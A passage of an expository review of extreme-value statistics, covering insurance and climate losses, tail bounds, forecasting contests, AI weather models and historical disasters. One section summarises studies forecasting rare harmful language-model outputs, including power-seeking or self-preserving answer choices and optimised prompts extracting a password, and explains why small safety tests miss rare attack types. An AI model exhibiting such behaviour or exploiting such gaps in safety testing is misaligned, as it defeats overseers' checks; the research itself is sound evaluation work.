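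| 100 | 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.14% |
| 1,000 | 0.0032% | 0.0010% | 0.015% |
| 10,000 | 0.0001% | 0.00002% | 0.0024% |

The predictive figures are closer to the truth up to 100 million and much too high at 10 billion. One record isn't enough to show which method is better, but when the tail is a power law, the methods' behaviour over many records is known exactly. Suppose an insurer has ten losses above its threshold and uses the plug-in fit to calculate the size that one in 1,000 losses above the threshold will exceed. Averaged over possible records, about one in 190 will exceed it. If the insurer uses the predictive formula instead, the average is one in 1,000, as intended.

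The predictive tail falls more slowly than any power of the loss size, so its expected loss is infinite. Values of alpha below 1 always receive some weight. Ruling them out doesn't help if the prior still gives weight to values arbitrarily close to 1. For the same reason, Cohen's worst-case expected shortfall is infinite for every possible record unless the analyst excludes values of alpha that fit badly. Averaging over parameters improves the estimated probability of a large loss, but using it to price unlimited cover requires a further assumption.

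### European climate losses

Pacifici, Padoan and Mysiak (2025), in *Predicting hazards of climate extremes*, applied the predictive approach to losses from floods, storms and extreme temperatures in the 27 countries of the European Union between 1980 and 2023. The worst 5% of events caused 64% of the total damage. From 2,341 usable daily losses, they kept the 118 above €1.34 billion, a threshold within a range where the estimated shape was stable. The maximum likelihood estimate of the shape was 0.36, and the Bayesian estimate was 0.40, with a 95% interval from 0.17 to 0.68. The tail is therefore probably heavy but has a finite mean.

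That interval is narrow by the standards of this field, but it leaves great uncertainty about losses larger than any recorded. The largest recorded loss was about €35 billion, in Germany in July 2021. With the scale held at its estimated value of €1.9 billion, a shape of 0.40 gives a loss above €100 billion about once in 800 years. A shape of 0.68 gives such a loss about once in 73 years, and a shape of 0.17 about once in 250,000 years. Letting the scale vary with the shape would narrow this range somewhat, because a lower scale usually accompanies a higher shape.

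Pacifici and colleagues estimate that the size exceeded by 1% of losses lies between €4.6 billion and €6.7 billion with 95% probability, a range that reflects uncertainty about the parameters. If a loss that large occurs, its size lies between €5.2 billion and €36.7 billion, also with 95% probability. The second interval is wider mainly because individual losses vary, and it would be nearly as wide if the parameters were known exactly. Averaging over parameters adds much less with 118 losses above the threshold than it does with ten.

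The dates they attach to their return levels look too early. They give €11.5 billion as the level for the end of 2024, a year ahead, because about one observation in 366 exceeds that size. That would be right if the record had one observation per day, but it has 2,341 over 44 years, or about 53 a year. The €11.5 billion level therefore has a return period of about seven years, and the €28 billion level they give for the end of 2029 has a return period of several decades.

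A second version of the model lets the frequency of extreme losses change over time but keeps the shape fixed. In this version, the share of losses above the threshold has been falling. Pacifici and colleagues explain that the number of extreme losses per year has been fairly stable, while the database now includes more small and medium losses, partly because of better reporting. The falling share therefore doesn't mean that a very large loss in a given year has become less likely.

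They also compare the model with two floods in 2024, which caused about $5 billion of damage in southern Germany and $11 billion around Valencia, Spain. Both losses fall inside predictive intervals that run from about €4 billion to €33 billion. This is weak support for the model because the intervals are wide and there are only two cases. They add that the intervals reflecting only parameter uncertainty don't fully capture these losses. The German loss is outside its interval, but it falls below it, so it doesn't suggest that the interval understates the danger.

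### Danish fires and the worst convex tail

In *Estimating the Tails of Loss Severity Distributions Using Extreme Value Theory* (1997), McNeil used Danish fire insurance losses from 1980 to 1990 to show how reinsurers can price cover for the highest losses. *Discussion of the Danish Data on Large Fire Insurance Losses* (1997) reports that several other techniques support his conclusions. The losses have become a standard test case. Lam and Mottet count 2,156 of them above one million kroner, and Embrechts, Frey and McNeil use a version with 2,167. The largest loss is 263 million kroner.

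In the 2005 notes, Embrechts and colleagues fit a generalised Pareto distribution to the 109 losses above 10 million kroner and estimate a shape parameter of 0.50, with a standard error of 0.14. They estimate the 99% quantile at 27.3 million kroner (interval 23.3 to 33.1 million) and the expected shortfall, the average loss beyond that quantile, at 58.2 million (interval 41.6 to 154.7 million). About 20 recorded losses lie above the quantile, so its value is fairly certain, but the expected shortfall is less certain because it also depends on losses larger than any recorded.

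Lam and Mottet consider a reinsurance contract that pays the part of each loss between 50 and 200 million kroner. Only seven recorded losses exceed 50 million. Fitting a generalised Pareto distribution to the losses above 10 million gives an expected payment per loss with a 95% interval of −0.03 to 0.23 million. A payment can't be negative, but the interval extends below zero because it treats the sampling error as symmetric.

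Lam and Mottet's alternative assumes only that the density is convex above some cut-off, so that the curve falls ever less steeply and has no bumps. All the common parametric tails have this property. The method needs the probability of a loss above the cut-off, and the height and slope of the density at the cut-off. It then searches all convex tails that match these three numbers for the one with the highest expected payment. They prove that, for contracts like this one, the search need only consider densities made of two straight segments. The worst tail either ends at a finite size or has a second segment that stretches out without limit.

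The 99-loss example shows how little convexity rules out. The true probability of a loss above 4.36 million is 11%. A straight line that starts at the true density at 4.36 million and falls at the true slope encloses an area of 3.3% before it reaches zero. Every convex tail with that starting density and slope must lie on or above the line, but the remaining 7.7% can lie under a nearly flat segment that extends arbitrarily far. Convexity therefore allows up to 7.7% of losses to exceed 100 million, or even 100 billion, although the true figure for 100 million is 0.1%. For unlimited cover, the worst case is infinite unless the area under the straight line already accounts for the whole tail.

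For the Danish contract, Lam and Mottet set the cut-off at 29 million kroner, leaving 15 losses above it. Their 95% upper bound on the expected payment is 1.99 million per loss, nearly nine times the upper end of the generalised Pareto interval. Much of that difference comes from assuming that the tail has a generalised Pareto shape, so an insurer that accepts the lower figure is relying on that assumption.

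The rest comes from the margins of error around the three estimated numbers. If all 15 losses above the cut-off had cost the reinsurer the full 150 million, the average payment over all losses in the data would have been only about 1.04 million. Lam and Mottet estimate the three numbers by kernel smoothing and resampling, and set the margins wide enough for all three to hold at once. They find the estimates very stable in this example. But a fixed bandwidth is least reliable where losses are sparse, and the slope of the density is harder to estimate than its height.

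They also tested both methods on 100 simulated samples of 200 lognormal losses, estimating the probability that a loss falls in each of several ranges increasingly far into the tail. The upper end of the 95% generalised Pareto interval was at least as high as the true probability in 62% of samples for the nearest range and 37% for the farthest. Their convex bound was at least as high in 94% to 100% of samples. But for the farthest range, the convex bound averaged about 660 times the true probability, while the upper end of the Pareto interval averaged about 30 times. Lam and Mottet recommend the Pareto fit to someone who needs the order of magnitude, and their own bound to someone who needs a guarantee.

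### A bound from the largest loss alone

Del Castillo and Puig propose a much simpler bound, which they describe as free of model risk, the risk of choosing the wrong model. For any size *x* at or above the sample maximum *K*, they put the exceedance probability at no more than

*K*/(*n* × *x*).

The formula starts from a theorem that the probability of a loss above *x* is at most the part of the expected loss that comes from losses above *x*, divided by *x*. Since the record contains no such losses, del Castillo and Puig replace that part of the expected loss with the largest recorded loss divided by *n*, the smallest positive value available from the record. This step turns a proven bound into an estimate, which can be too low.

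At the sample maximum, the formula gives 1/*n*, close to the average from the rank rule. The true tail mass is below 1/*n* in only about 63% of records. Tripling the bound gives the 95% limit that follows from rank alone, and multiplying it by five raises the share to 99.3%. Del Castillo and Puig prefer the bound without a multiplier, because the multiplied bounds usually overstate the tail mass several times over.

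The formula works well in the 99-loss example, giving 0.22% for a loss above 100 million, about twice the true probability. The bound falls as 1/*x*, like a power law with an alpha of 1, so it becomes more conservative for larger losses if the true tail is lighter. If the true alpha is below 1, the bound eventually falls below the true probability, however large the multiplier. The method excludes this case by assuming a finite mean, but the curve it produces has an infinite mean, so it can't be used to price unlimited cover.

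A finite mean isn't enough to make the bound hold either. Suppose again that one loss in 10,000 is really 100 billion. The mean is still finite, but about 99% of records would contain no such loss. From the 99 losses in the example, the bound on the probability of a loss above 50 billion is about 1 in 230,000. The true probability is 1 in 10,000, so the bound is well below it even after multiplying by five. To extend the bound beyond the maximum, del Castillo and Puig's proof requires that *x* times the exceedance probability keep falling as *x* grows. No record can confirm this assumption about the shape of the tail above its largest loss.

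The bound also assumes independent losses, which is doubtful in del Castillo and Puig's own application to the Dow Jones data, where six of the eight largest daily falls occurred in March 2020. The bound implies a return period of at least 11.6 years for a fall of more than 20%, compared with 47 years from the heaviest-tailed of the three Pareto fits. Del Castillo and Puig compare the largest fall in the record with quantiles from those same three fits to argue that it is high enough for the bound to hold, so the check depends on the models that the bound was supposed to avoid.

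## Tests where the larger losses could be checked

Waiting for new losses is a slow way to check a tail estimate. In the 99-loss example, the plug-in and predictive estimates of the probability of a loss above 100 million were 0.05% and 0.14%. Over the next 1,000 losses, these estimates imply averages of 0.5 and 1.4 losses of that size, so an insurer that sees none, one or two learns little about which estimate is better. It would need about 10,000 losses, over which the plug-in estimate implies an average of five that large and the predictive estimate implies 14.

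Researchers have two ways to test these estimates without waiting for larger losses to occur. Some simulate losses from a distribution they have chosen, so they know the exact probability of a loss of any size, but the simulated losses are only as realistic as that distribution. Others take a very large sample, fit a model to a small part of it and check the result against the rest. The sample can consist of real losses, but researchers can't use it to check estimates far above its largest loss.

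### Simulated losses and blind contests

Buch-Kroman, in *Comparison of tail performance of the Champernowne transformed kernel density estimator*, used simulated losses to compare three estimators. They were the Champernowne method with its parameters fitted to the tail, the generalised Pareto distribution, and the g-and-h distribution, which stretches a standard normal variable *Z* by the formula

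((e^(*gZ*) − 1)/*g*) × e^(*hZ*²/2).

In the g-and-h distribution, *g* controls the skewness and *h* the heaviness of the tail. The Champernowne method generally estimated the tail best, and it also estimated the density over the whole range of losses better than the g-and-h did.

Such a ranking depends on which distributions the researcher simulates, and in this comparison the researcher who proposed the winning method also designed the test. With *g* = 2 and *h* = 0.2, the g-and-h distribution has a power-law tail whose alpha is eventually 5. Around the size exceeded by one loss in 44, however, the exceedance probability falls as if alpha were about 1, and even around the size exceeded by one in 30,000, it falls as if alpha were 1.5. A generalised Pareto distribution fitted to the top few percent of these losses would greatly overstate the probability of much larger ones, but the same fit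 would have no such bias if the losses followed an exact power law.

Blind contests remove that conflict. The Extreme Value Analysis conferences run data challenges in which only the organisers know the answers. In 2019, 22 teams registered to predict extremes of surface temperature in the Red Sea. *EVA 2019 data competition* (2019) reports that the winning team's error score was 53% below that of the organisers' benchmark method, though a team that missed the deadline would have beaten the winner.

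The 2023 challenge used simulated environmental data from an invented country called Utopia. *Modern extreme value statistics for Utopian extremes* (2023), by the winning team, describes four tasks, seven competing teams and true distributions that were known but highly complex. *Extreme value methods for estimating rare events in Utopia* (André, Campbell and colleagues, 2023) explains that in one task, teams had to estimate the level exceeded once in 200 years of 300 days, or with a chance of 1 in 60,000 on any day. They had 21,000 daily observations, or 70 such years, so they had to extrapolate to a period only about three times as long as their record. A sample of that size has about a 30% chance of containing a value above the target level.

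*Modeling Extreme Events* (Buriticá, Hentschel and colleagues, 2024) reports the contest's most accurate quantile estimates for single variables. The team used neural networks for one task, and for the 200-year level they tuned their estimate to a scoring rule that penalised low answers more heavily. The 200-year task had only one true value, so an unjustified method can score well by luck. *An utopic adventure in the modelling of conditional univariate and multivariate extremes* (2023), by another team, reports that a team could have ignored all the explanatory variables in that task and still come very close to the true value.

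That team also found that the contest could not distinguish the models by coverage, the share of their intervals that contained the true value. One task asked for 50% intervals around the level exceeded once in 10,000 observations. Even with 100 independent intervals, a method with exactly the right coverage could easily produce 40 to 60 that contained the true value. The team concluded that neither of the contest's metrics was very trustworthy at the highest levels.

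In 2025 the teams received four runs of a climate simulation, each with 165 years of daily rainfall at 25 sites around Asheville, North Carolina. They had to estimate how many days in such a run would meet rare conditions, such as a very high total across all the sites. Boulin and Haufs (2025), in *Extrapolating into the Extremes with Minimum Distance Estimation*, reduced each condition to a single number per day and fitted a generalised Pareto distribution to the highest values. This simple approach won the preliminary round against ten other teams and finished in the top three in two of the six categories. These results suggest that the generalised Pareto family is at least competitive when extrapolating moderately far beyond the data, on data its users did not choose.

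### The worst of 90,000 queries

Researchers can check much longer extrapolations with language models, because they can easily generate more data. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) aimed to use a small safety test to predict how badly a model might behave in much wider use. Each answer either shows the unwanted behaviour or doesn't, so a test with no failures would give them only zeros to extrapolate from. They therefore used each query's elicitation probability, the chance that it produces the behaviour, which can be tiny without being zero. The highest elicitation probability in a set of queries corresponds to the largest loss in a record.

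Jones and colleagues' Gumbel-tail method converts each probability *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*), keeps the ten highest scores, and fits a straight line to the logarithm of the share of queries above each score. Extending this line to a share of 1/*n* forecasts the worst of *n* queries. In extreme value theory terms, the method assumes that the scores have a shape parameter of zero. It is named after the Gumbel distribution, one of the limiting distributions for maxima.

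Under this assumption, each time the number of queries grows tenfold, the logarithm of the highest probability shrinks by a constant factor. If the highest probability is 10^−8 among 100 queries and 10^−4 among 1,000, the exponent has halved, so the forecast is 10^−2 for 10,000 queries and 10^−1 for 100,000.

In the main test, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances and calculated the probability that each of four versions of Anthropic's Claude models would give a particular harmful answer. They used 100, 500 or 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. For comparison, they fitted a normal distribution to all the scores, which amounts to a lognormal distribution for −log *p*.

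| | Gumbel-tail method | Lognormal fit |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, in orders of magnitude | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |

An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50. The Gumbel-tail forecast was within one order of magnitude of the truth 72% of the time. If both figures cover the same set of forecasts, the other 28% were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, or a factor of about 3,000. Many of these errors may matter little, because the probabilities were so small that the average absolute error stayed below 0.02. The method also tends to err on the safe side, since its forecasts are too low less often than the half expected from an unbiased method.

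Jones and colleagues also forecast a kind of tail mass, the share of queries whose probability exceeds a level that almost no test query reached. The methods differed much more on this measure. As the test set grew from 100 to 1,000 queries, the average error of the Gumbel-tail method fell from 0.84 to 0.76 orders of magnitude, while that of the lognormal fit rose from 3.31 to 4.04. The larger test sets covered rarer levels, which may explain some of the rise. But ordinary cases also largely determine the lognormal fit, as they do a maximum likelihood Champernowne fit, so adding more of them doesn't correct its tail.

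The Gumbel-tail method had a smaller advantage over the lognormal fit when the behaviour was less rare. In a second experiment, the researchers varied a model's standing instructions and forecast how likely it was to choose a power-seeking or self-preserving answer to multiple-choice questions. When no instruction in the test set made such an answer more likely than not, the average absolute error was 0.14 for the Gumbel-tail method and 0.18 for the lognormal fit. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) also found in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that extreme value forecasts could predict the worst-case harm on unseen queries, although rewording a query could change its risk by orders of magnitude.

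### Why the same forecast failed on real prompts

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tested the Gumbel-tail method on prompts written by real users. They took 85,601 English prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations, and calculated the probability that a model's reply to each one would begin with an offensive word. For eleven models with 270 million to 32 billion parameters, they used 44 prompts to forecast the highest probability in larger sets, then compared the forecasts with the actual values. They repeated each setting 200 times.

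The forecast was too low for all eleven models. At the set size where each model's forecast did worst, the true highest probability was typically between 5 and 246 times the forecast. The factor showed no clear trend with model size. Among Google's Gemma 3 models, it was 55 for the smallest, 5 for the next and 246 for the largest.

These factors describe the worst set size for each model, so they overstate the typical error. A sample of 44 is also very small for this method. Its ten highest scores make up nearly a quarter of the sample, compared with 1% in the largest test sets of Jones and colleagues. In a separate analysis of a similar offensive-word score, Schwarzer and Niekum always extrapolated to a set ten times as large as the sample. The forecast was too low on average from 1,000 prompts, slightly too high from 5,000 and much too high from 25,000. The method therefore does not always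 underestimate, even on similar data.

To explain such results, Schwarzer and Niekum split the forecast error into parts, one of which is sampling noise. The method treats the highest of 99 scores as a one-in-100 score, but its true rarity varies between samples, and the geometric average is about one in 177. The method therefore tends to treat high scores as more common than they are, so its forecasts are too high on average. With ten scores and a tenfold extrapolation, a forecast for *n* queries is on average about right for 2.2*n* queries.

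A different rule for assigning rarities can make this noise average exactly zero, but does not remove its scatter. Fitting the line to more scores usually reduces the scatter. A larger sample helps if it allows a fit to more scores or a shorter extrapolation. If the line still uses ten scores and extends by the same factor, the noise is just as large relative to the slope of the tail.

Another part of the error comes from curvature. The forecast is too high if the scores have a lighter tail than the straight line assumes, and too low if they have a heavier one. This error shrinks relative to the noise as the sample grows for normal and lognormal tails, but not for power-law tails or scores with a maximum. A generalised Pareto fit can follow both those shapes, so it reduces the error if its estimated shape is right. Using more scores can increase the error, because the line then has to fit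 a longer stretch of the curve.

Forecasting is particularly difficult when the maximum possible score is just above the highest one sampled. In three of the WildChat scores that Schwarzer and Niekum examined, the tail seemed to flatten towards a ceiling above the highest sampled scores, and the forecasts exceeded that ceiling.

The rest of the error arises when the larger set contains a rare kind of input that the sample lacks. Schwarzer and Niekum built such a case from a game in which users try to make a model reveal a password. Computer-optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts. A sample of 44 prompts has an 87% chance of containing none of them, while a set of 891 has a 94% chance of containing at least one. If the sample contains none, all its scores come from ordinary prompts, while the highest score in the larger set probably comes from an optimised attack.

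No estimator based only on the sample's scores can correct this, because those scores contain no information about the missing kind. Bahadur and Savage's proof relies on the same possibility of a huge loss too rare to appear in the record. More data helps only if it includes an example of the missing kind. In the password game, a sample would need about 935 prompts to have a 95% chance of including an optimised attack. But larger sets also contain rarer kinds. A kind that makes up one input in 20,000 has a 95% chance of being absent from a sample of 1,000 and a 99% chance of appearing among 100,000 inputs.

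| Source of error | Effect on the forecast | What a larger sample can do | What a better estimator can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling noise | Usually too high on average | Reduce it, by allowing more scores or a shorter extrapolation | Remove the average error but not the scatter |
| Curvature of the tail | Too high for light tails, too low for heavy ones | Reduce it for some tails, such as the lognormal | Reduce it if the fitted shape is right |
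| Missing kinds of input | Too low | Remove it only if the sample includes the missing kind | Nothing |

Schwarzer and Niekum responded by training a small model so that its highest scores on new prompts fell close to the line fitted to a sample. In the password game, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60, while statistically correcting the forecasts reduced it by a factor of less than 6. Insurers can't change the source of most losses in this way. Their nearest equivalent is a policy limit, which makes their own largest losses more predictable by capping what they pay.

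### Weather beyond the training record

AI weather models are trained on several decades of past weather, and later years include values outside the range of that data. Physics-based models solve equations of atmospheric motion, which apply equally to record-breaking and ordinary values. Comparing the two kinds of model on record-breaking weather therefore tests whether patterns learned from data hold outside its range.

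In early tests, physics-based models did better than AI models. Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested three AI models on heat, cold and wind more extreme than any local value from 1979 to 2017. The AI models underestimated how often records were broken and by how much, and their errors grew with the margin by which a record was broken. Engelke and colleagues cited this study as an example of data-driven models extrapolating poorly.

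But those AI models each gave a single forecast, and *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) argues that even a perfect model of this kind would show the same pattern. A model trained on squared error learns to predict the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose tomorrow's temperature follows a normal distribution with a mean of 38°C and a standard deviation of 1°C, and the local record is 40°C. The best single forecast is 38°C. On the rare days that break the record, the temperature averages about 40.4°C, so the forecast looks about 2.4 degrees too low. On days above 41°C, it looks about 3.3 degrees too low on average.

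Judging forecasts only on days when a record fell also rewards a model for predicting too many records. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), co-written by the earlier study's lead researcher, compared several scoring methods on the same forecasts for 2022. The physics-based model tended to do best on observed records alone, while AI models generally did better when the score also counted false alarms. The AI models' errors were mostly missed records, and the physics-based model's were mostly false alarms. The choice of score can also favour AI models, because one of the scores used penalises a false alarm three times as heavily as an equally large miss.

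*Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) recalibrated each model's single forecasts in the same way before scoring them. The AI models' forecasts were then more informative than the physics-based models' in most settings, including for record-breaking events. These scores measure how useful the forecasts could be after an ideal correction, so they may be less useful in practice.

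Ensembles avoid much of this difficulty. They produce many possible forecasts, and the share of forecasts above a record gives the probability of breaking it. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared two AI ensembles with the leading physics-based one, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, on record heat over land in 2022. Depending on how far ahead the forecasts were made, 39% to 45% of the records were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for one AI ensemble and 11% to 21% for the other.

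An ensemble can reduce such misses by spreading its forecasts more widely. A standard statistical correction reduced the physics-based ensemble's misses to between 9% and 16%, but the corrected ensemble then predicted too many records. In three-day forecasts, records occurred 0.72 times as often as its probabilities implied, compared with 1.48 times for the uncorrected ensemble and 0.94 to 0.97 times for the AI ensembles. The AI ensembles therefore missed fewer records without raising too many false alarms.

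Van Velthoven and colleagues compared four AI ensembles with the same physics-based one, raising the threshold step by step above the old records. The AI ensembles did better for heat and cold at almost every step, and their advantage for heat grew. Their advantage for wind shrank at higher thresholds and longer lead times. Biegert and colleagues cite evaluations in which AI models predicted the tracks of tropical cyclones at least as well as physics-based models, but also several studies in which AI models underestimated the cyclones' strength and peak winds.

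The heat results also disagree about the physics-based ensemble. Wessel and colleagues found that it predicted too few heat records, while Van Velthoven and colleagues found that it predicted too many of the most extreme ones. The two studies used different thresholds and checked the forecasts against different reconstructions of the weather. Van Velthoven and colleagues show that changing only the reconstruction can reverse the ranking of two models, so uncertainty about the actual weather can affect which forecast of records looks better.

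A local temperature record also differs less from these models' training data than a record loss does from the data behind a loss model. On 19 July 2022, the temperature in London was higher than every physics-based forecast made three and a half days earlier. But temperatures that break records in London are ordinary in hotter places, so an AI model's training data probably include many similar ones.

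### When the source changes

In the simulation contests and the main language-model tests, the small and larger samples were exchangeable by design because both came from the same unchanging source. These tests can therefore show whether a method estimates the shape of a tail correctly, but not whether future losses will resemble past ones. Jones and colleagues note that people who misuse a model may adapt their queries to it, a change their tests did not cover.

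In one test, Schwarzer and Niekum drew the samples for the password game only from the mildest family of prompts and the larger sets from the others, and the squared forecast error rose from 3.08 to 13.83. They also prove that two sources can be almost identical by common statistical measures and still have very different extremes. Their construction adds a new kind of input that makes up two of every *n* inputs. For large *n* this hardly changes the distribution as a whole, but the score that one input in *n* exceeds can rise by any chosen amount.

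The weather tests do involve a changing source, since heat records over land are now broken several times more often than they would be in a stable climate, as Van Velthoven and colleagues point out. But the models in these tests start from the state of the atmosphere at most ten days before the event, and an insurer setting next year's premiums has no comparable information. The tests show that learned relationships between today's weather and next week's can hold beyond past records, but using those relationships is a different task from estimating the probability of a record loss from a list of earlier losses.

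The tests also cover a limited range. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts for sets up to about a thousand times the size of the sample, and they expect the same line to extend to billions of queries. A set that large would include many more kinds of query that a sample of 1,000 is unlikely to contain. Most loss records can't support even the shorter test. Holding back 90 times as many years as the 23 in the California earthquake series would require about 2,000 years of claims, with the same buildings and insurance policies throughout.

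## Record-breaking events judged from the data before them

After a disaster, a statistician can fit a model to the data up to the day before and calculate the probability the model would have given the event. This resembles testing a model on held-back data, but only one observation is held back, and the analyst has already seen it. Such analyses have been published for the Venezuelan rainstorm of 1999, the stock market crash of 1987 and the attacks of 11 September 2001.

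### Rain in Venezuela, December 1999

In mid-December 1999, Maiquetía airport, on the coast of Venezuela, received 120, 410.4 and 290 mm of rain on three successive days after an unusually wet fortnight. Floods and landslides killed an estimated 30,000 people. The airport had daily measurements from 1961 and yearly maxima from 1951. Before the storm, the wettest day since 1961 had brought about 140 mm, roughly a third of the new record.

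The usual method in the region was to fit a Gumbel distribution, the extreme value distribution with a shape parameter of zero, to the yearly maxima. Fitted to the data up to 1998, it gives 410.4 mm a return period of 17.6 million years. Coles and Pericchi (2003), in *Anticipating catastrophes through extreme value modelling*, reanalysed the same data and found the event far more plausible. Sisson, Pericchi and Coles (2005), in *A case for a reassessment of the risks of extreme hydrological hazards*, list plug-in and predictive estimates of the return period under different models.

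| Model fitted to rainfall before the disaster | Return period of 410.4 mm (years) |
|---|---|
| Gumbel, yearly maxima, plug-in | 17,600,000 |
| Gumbel, yearly maxima, predictive | 2,170,000 |
| Generalised extreme value, yearly maxima, plug-in | 4,280 |
| Generalised extreme value, yearly maxima, predictive | 660 |
| Daily rainfall above a threshold, predictive | 260 |
| Daily rainfall above a threshold, two seasons, predictive | 130 |

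Most of the reduction comes from letting the data determine the shape, which divides the plug-in return period by about 4,100. Averaging over the parameters then divides it by 6.5, using daily data by 2.5, and separating the seasons by 2. The season model uses the rainfall data to estimate when each season starts and ends. Sisson and colleagues also let the number of seasons vary, which barely changed the result.

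An event with a return period of 130 years has about a one in three chance of happening within 50 years, which matches the figure Sisson and colleagues report. Strictly, the chance should be a little lower, because the same parameters apply to all 50 years, so the years are not independent for someone who is unsure of those parameters.

Süveges and Davison (2010), in *Model misspecification in peaks over threshold analysis*, doubt that the earlier data support a figure as definite as 130 years. Coles and Pericchi had used a threshold that about 4% of days exceeded. Süveges and Davison found that, at that level, the estimated parameters still changed as the threshold rose, although a generalised Pareto tail should keep the same shape. They also objected that the model treated very wet days as independent, when such days tend to come in runs. Counting each day in a run as separate evidence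 can make the estimates look more certain than they are.

Their own fits covered December to April, left out December 1999, and kept only the wettest day of each run. They tried two thresholds that their diagnostic tests had not ruled out.

| Share of days above the threshold | Estimated shape (standard error) | Return period without December 1999 | Return period with December 1999 |
|---|---|---|---|
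| 3% | 0.27 (0.14) | about 600 years | 65 years |
| 1% | −0.03 (0.14) | about 30 million years | 300 years |

Neither fit looked poor when Süveges and Davison plotted it against the data, yet the choice of threshold changed the return period by a factor of 50,000. The higher threshold gave the absurd answer, even though the usual advice is to prefer a higher threshold because the limit theorem applies better there.

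Their explanation is that the record mixes different kinds of storm. Suppose that most heavy rain comes from frequent storms with a light tail, and a little comes from a rarer kind with a heavy tail. The frequent kind can dominate the days just above a high threshold, so raising the threshold hides the rarer kind instead of isolating it. Süveges and Davison fitted such a mixture in *A case study of a "Dragon-King"* (2012). A survey of similar events, *Dragon-kings* (2012), reports that the mixture has three types of rainy spell. Long spells have a heavy tail, and the two single-day types have a maximum possible size.

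A "dragon-king" is an extreme event that comes from a different process than ordinary events, and *Dragon-kings* counts the Venezuelan storm as one. But the mixture model used data that included the storm, so although it gives a plausible account of the three days of rain, it is weak evidence that anyone could have identified the heavy-tailed type in November 1999, before the storm.

Older reports from the area would have helped more. Belzile and Davison (2020), in *Improved inference on risk measures for univariate extremes*, mention floods in February 1951, when 282 mm of rain reportedly fell at Maiquetía over consecutive days and a neighbouring mountain station recorded 529 mm. The daily series starts ten years later and contains nothing comparable. They used that series up to November 1999 to estimate the median of the wettest day in 50 years at 148 mm, with a 95% interval of 109 to 247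 mm. A total of 410 mm doesn't contradict this, since half of all 50-year periods should exceed the median, but someone who used the interval as a guide to the worst plausible day would have been badly misled.

### The stock market crash of October 1987

An exercise in *Maxima and Worst Cases* (Embrechts, Frey and McNeil, 2005) is set on the evening of Friday 16 October 1987. The S&P 500 index of American shares had fallen 5.25% that day, its largest daily fall since 1962, and 9.21% over the week. The data are the largest daily percentage falls in each year from 1960 to 1987, with 1987 cut off at that Friday. The largest of these 28 falls was 6.68%, in 1962.

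A fitted generalised extreme value distribution had an estimated shape parameter of 0.33 (standard error 0.21). It gave a 2.7% chance that the next year's largest fall would exceed all earlier ones, and a forty-year return level of 6.83%. On Monday 19 October the index fell by more than 20%.

The 2.7% is close to the 1 in 29, or 3.4%, that follows from rank alone. The model also estimates how large a new record would be. Under the fitted parameters, a year has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a daily fall of more than 20%, so about one record in 26 would be that large, which makes the crash surprising but not implausible under this model.

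A Gumbel distribution fitted to the same 28 falls implies that a fall of 20% happens once in several billion years. The ordinary likelihood test narrowly fails to reject that distribution at the 5% level, so an analyst who wanted the simpler model could have defended using it on the Friday evening.

Embrechts and colleagues recommend an asymmetric interval for the return level, containing every value that the data don't make too unlikely. For these 28 falls, the 95% interval runs from just under 5% to just over 20%. The upper end is about the size of the crash, so the interval was a better warning than the estimate of 6.83%. The interval is wide mainly because the shape parameter is uncertain. With the other two parameters fixed, raising the shape by two standard errors makes a 20% fall a sixty-year event, while lowering it by the same amount makes any fall above about 10% impossible.

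The model of yearly maxima also gives such a fall the same probability in a calm year as in a turbulent one, even though Monday followed the most turbulent week in years. Embrechts, Frey and McNeil (2005) describe a more advanced method, which they apply to S&P data that include the crash. It estimates how variable returns are on each day, divides each return by that estimate, and fits a generalised Pareto tail to the results. If recent turbulence has doubled the expected variability, a 20% fall counts as a 10% fall would in normal times. Such a model could have raised the estimated danger on the Friday. An estimate over several decades, however, still depends on the tail of the scaled returns, which is fitted to few observations.

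### The attacks of 11 September 2001

Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, asked whether the attacks of 11 September were too deadly to belong to the same distribution as other terrorism. Their database lists 13,274 deadly attacks worldwide from 1968 to 2007. They removed the attack on New York, which killed 2,749 people. The largest remaining attack was a bombing in Sinjar, Iraq, which killed about 500.

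The method draws a new sample of the same size from the remaining attacks, with repeats allowed, and fits a tail model to the attacks in it that killed at least ten people. It then calculates the chance that at least one attack in a sample of that size would kill 2,749 or more people. The method averages this chance over 10,000 samples for each of several tail models. In the power-law model, alpha is about 1.4.

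| Tail model | Chance of at least one such attack, 1968–2007 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Log-normal | 11% | 6–17% |
| Stretched exponential | 19% | 12–27% |
| Power law from ten deaths | 30% | 20–41% |
| Power law, starting point also estimated | 35% | 18–67% |

Statistical tests could not distinguish between the three families, so Clauset and Woodard present the results side by side and give the range as 11% to 35%, which covers only the point estimates. The intervals together run from 6% to 67%. Clauset and Woodard conclude that an attack of this size was not a statistical outlier. The gap between the two largest attacks supports this, because in a power law with an alpha of 1.4, the largest observation is at least 5.5 times the second largest in about 9% of samples of any size.

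Other ways of choosing and dividing the data give a wider spread of estimates. A second database, with a broader definition of terrorism, produced an estimate of 53%. Fitting each type of weapon separately produced 56%. For attacks in economically developed countries, the estimate was 3% when the fitting method determined where the tail began and 22% when the tail began at ten deaths. All these estimates exceed 1%, the level above which Clauset and Woodard treat an event as not unlikely, but the highest is nearly 20 times the lowest.

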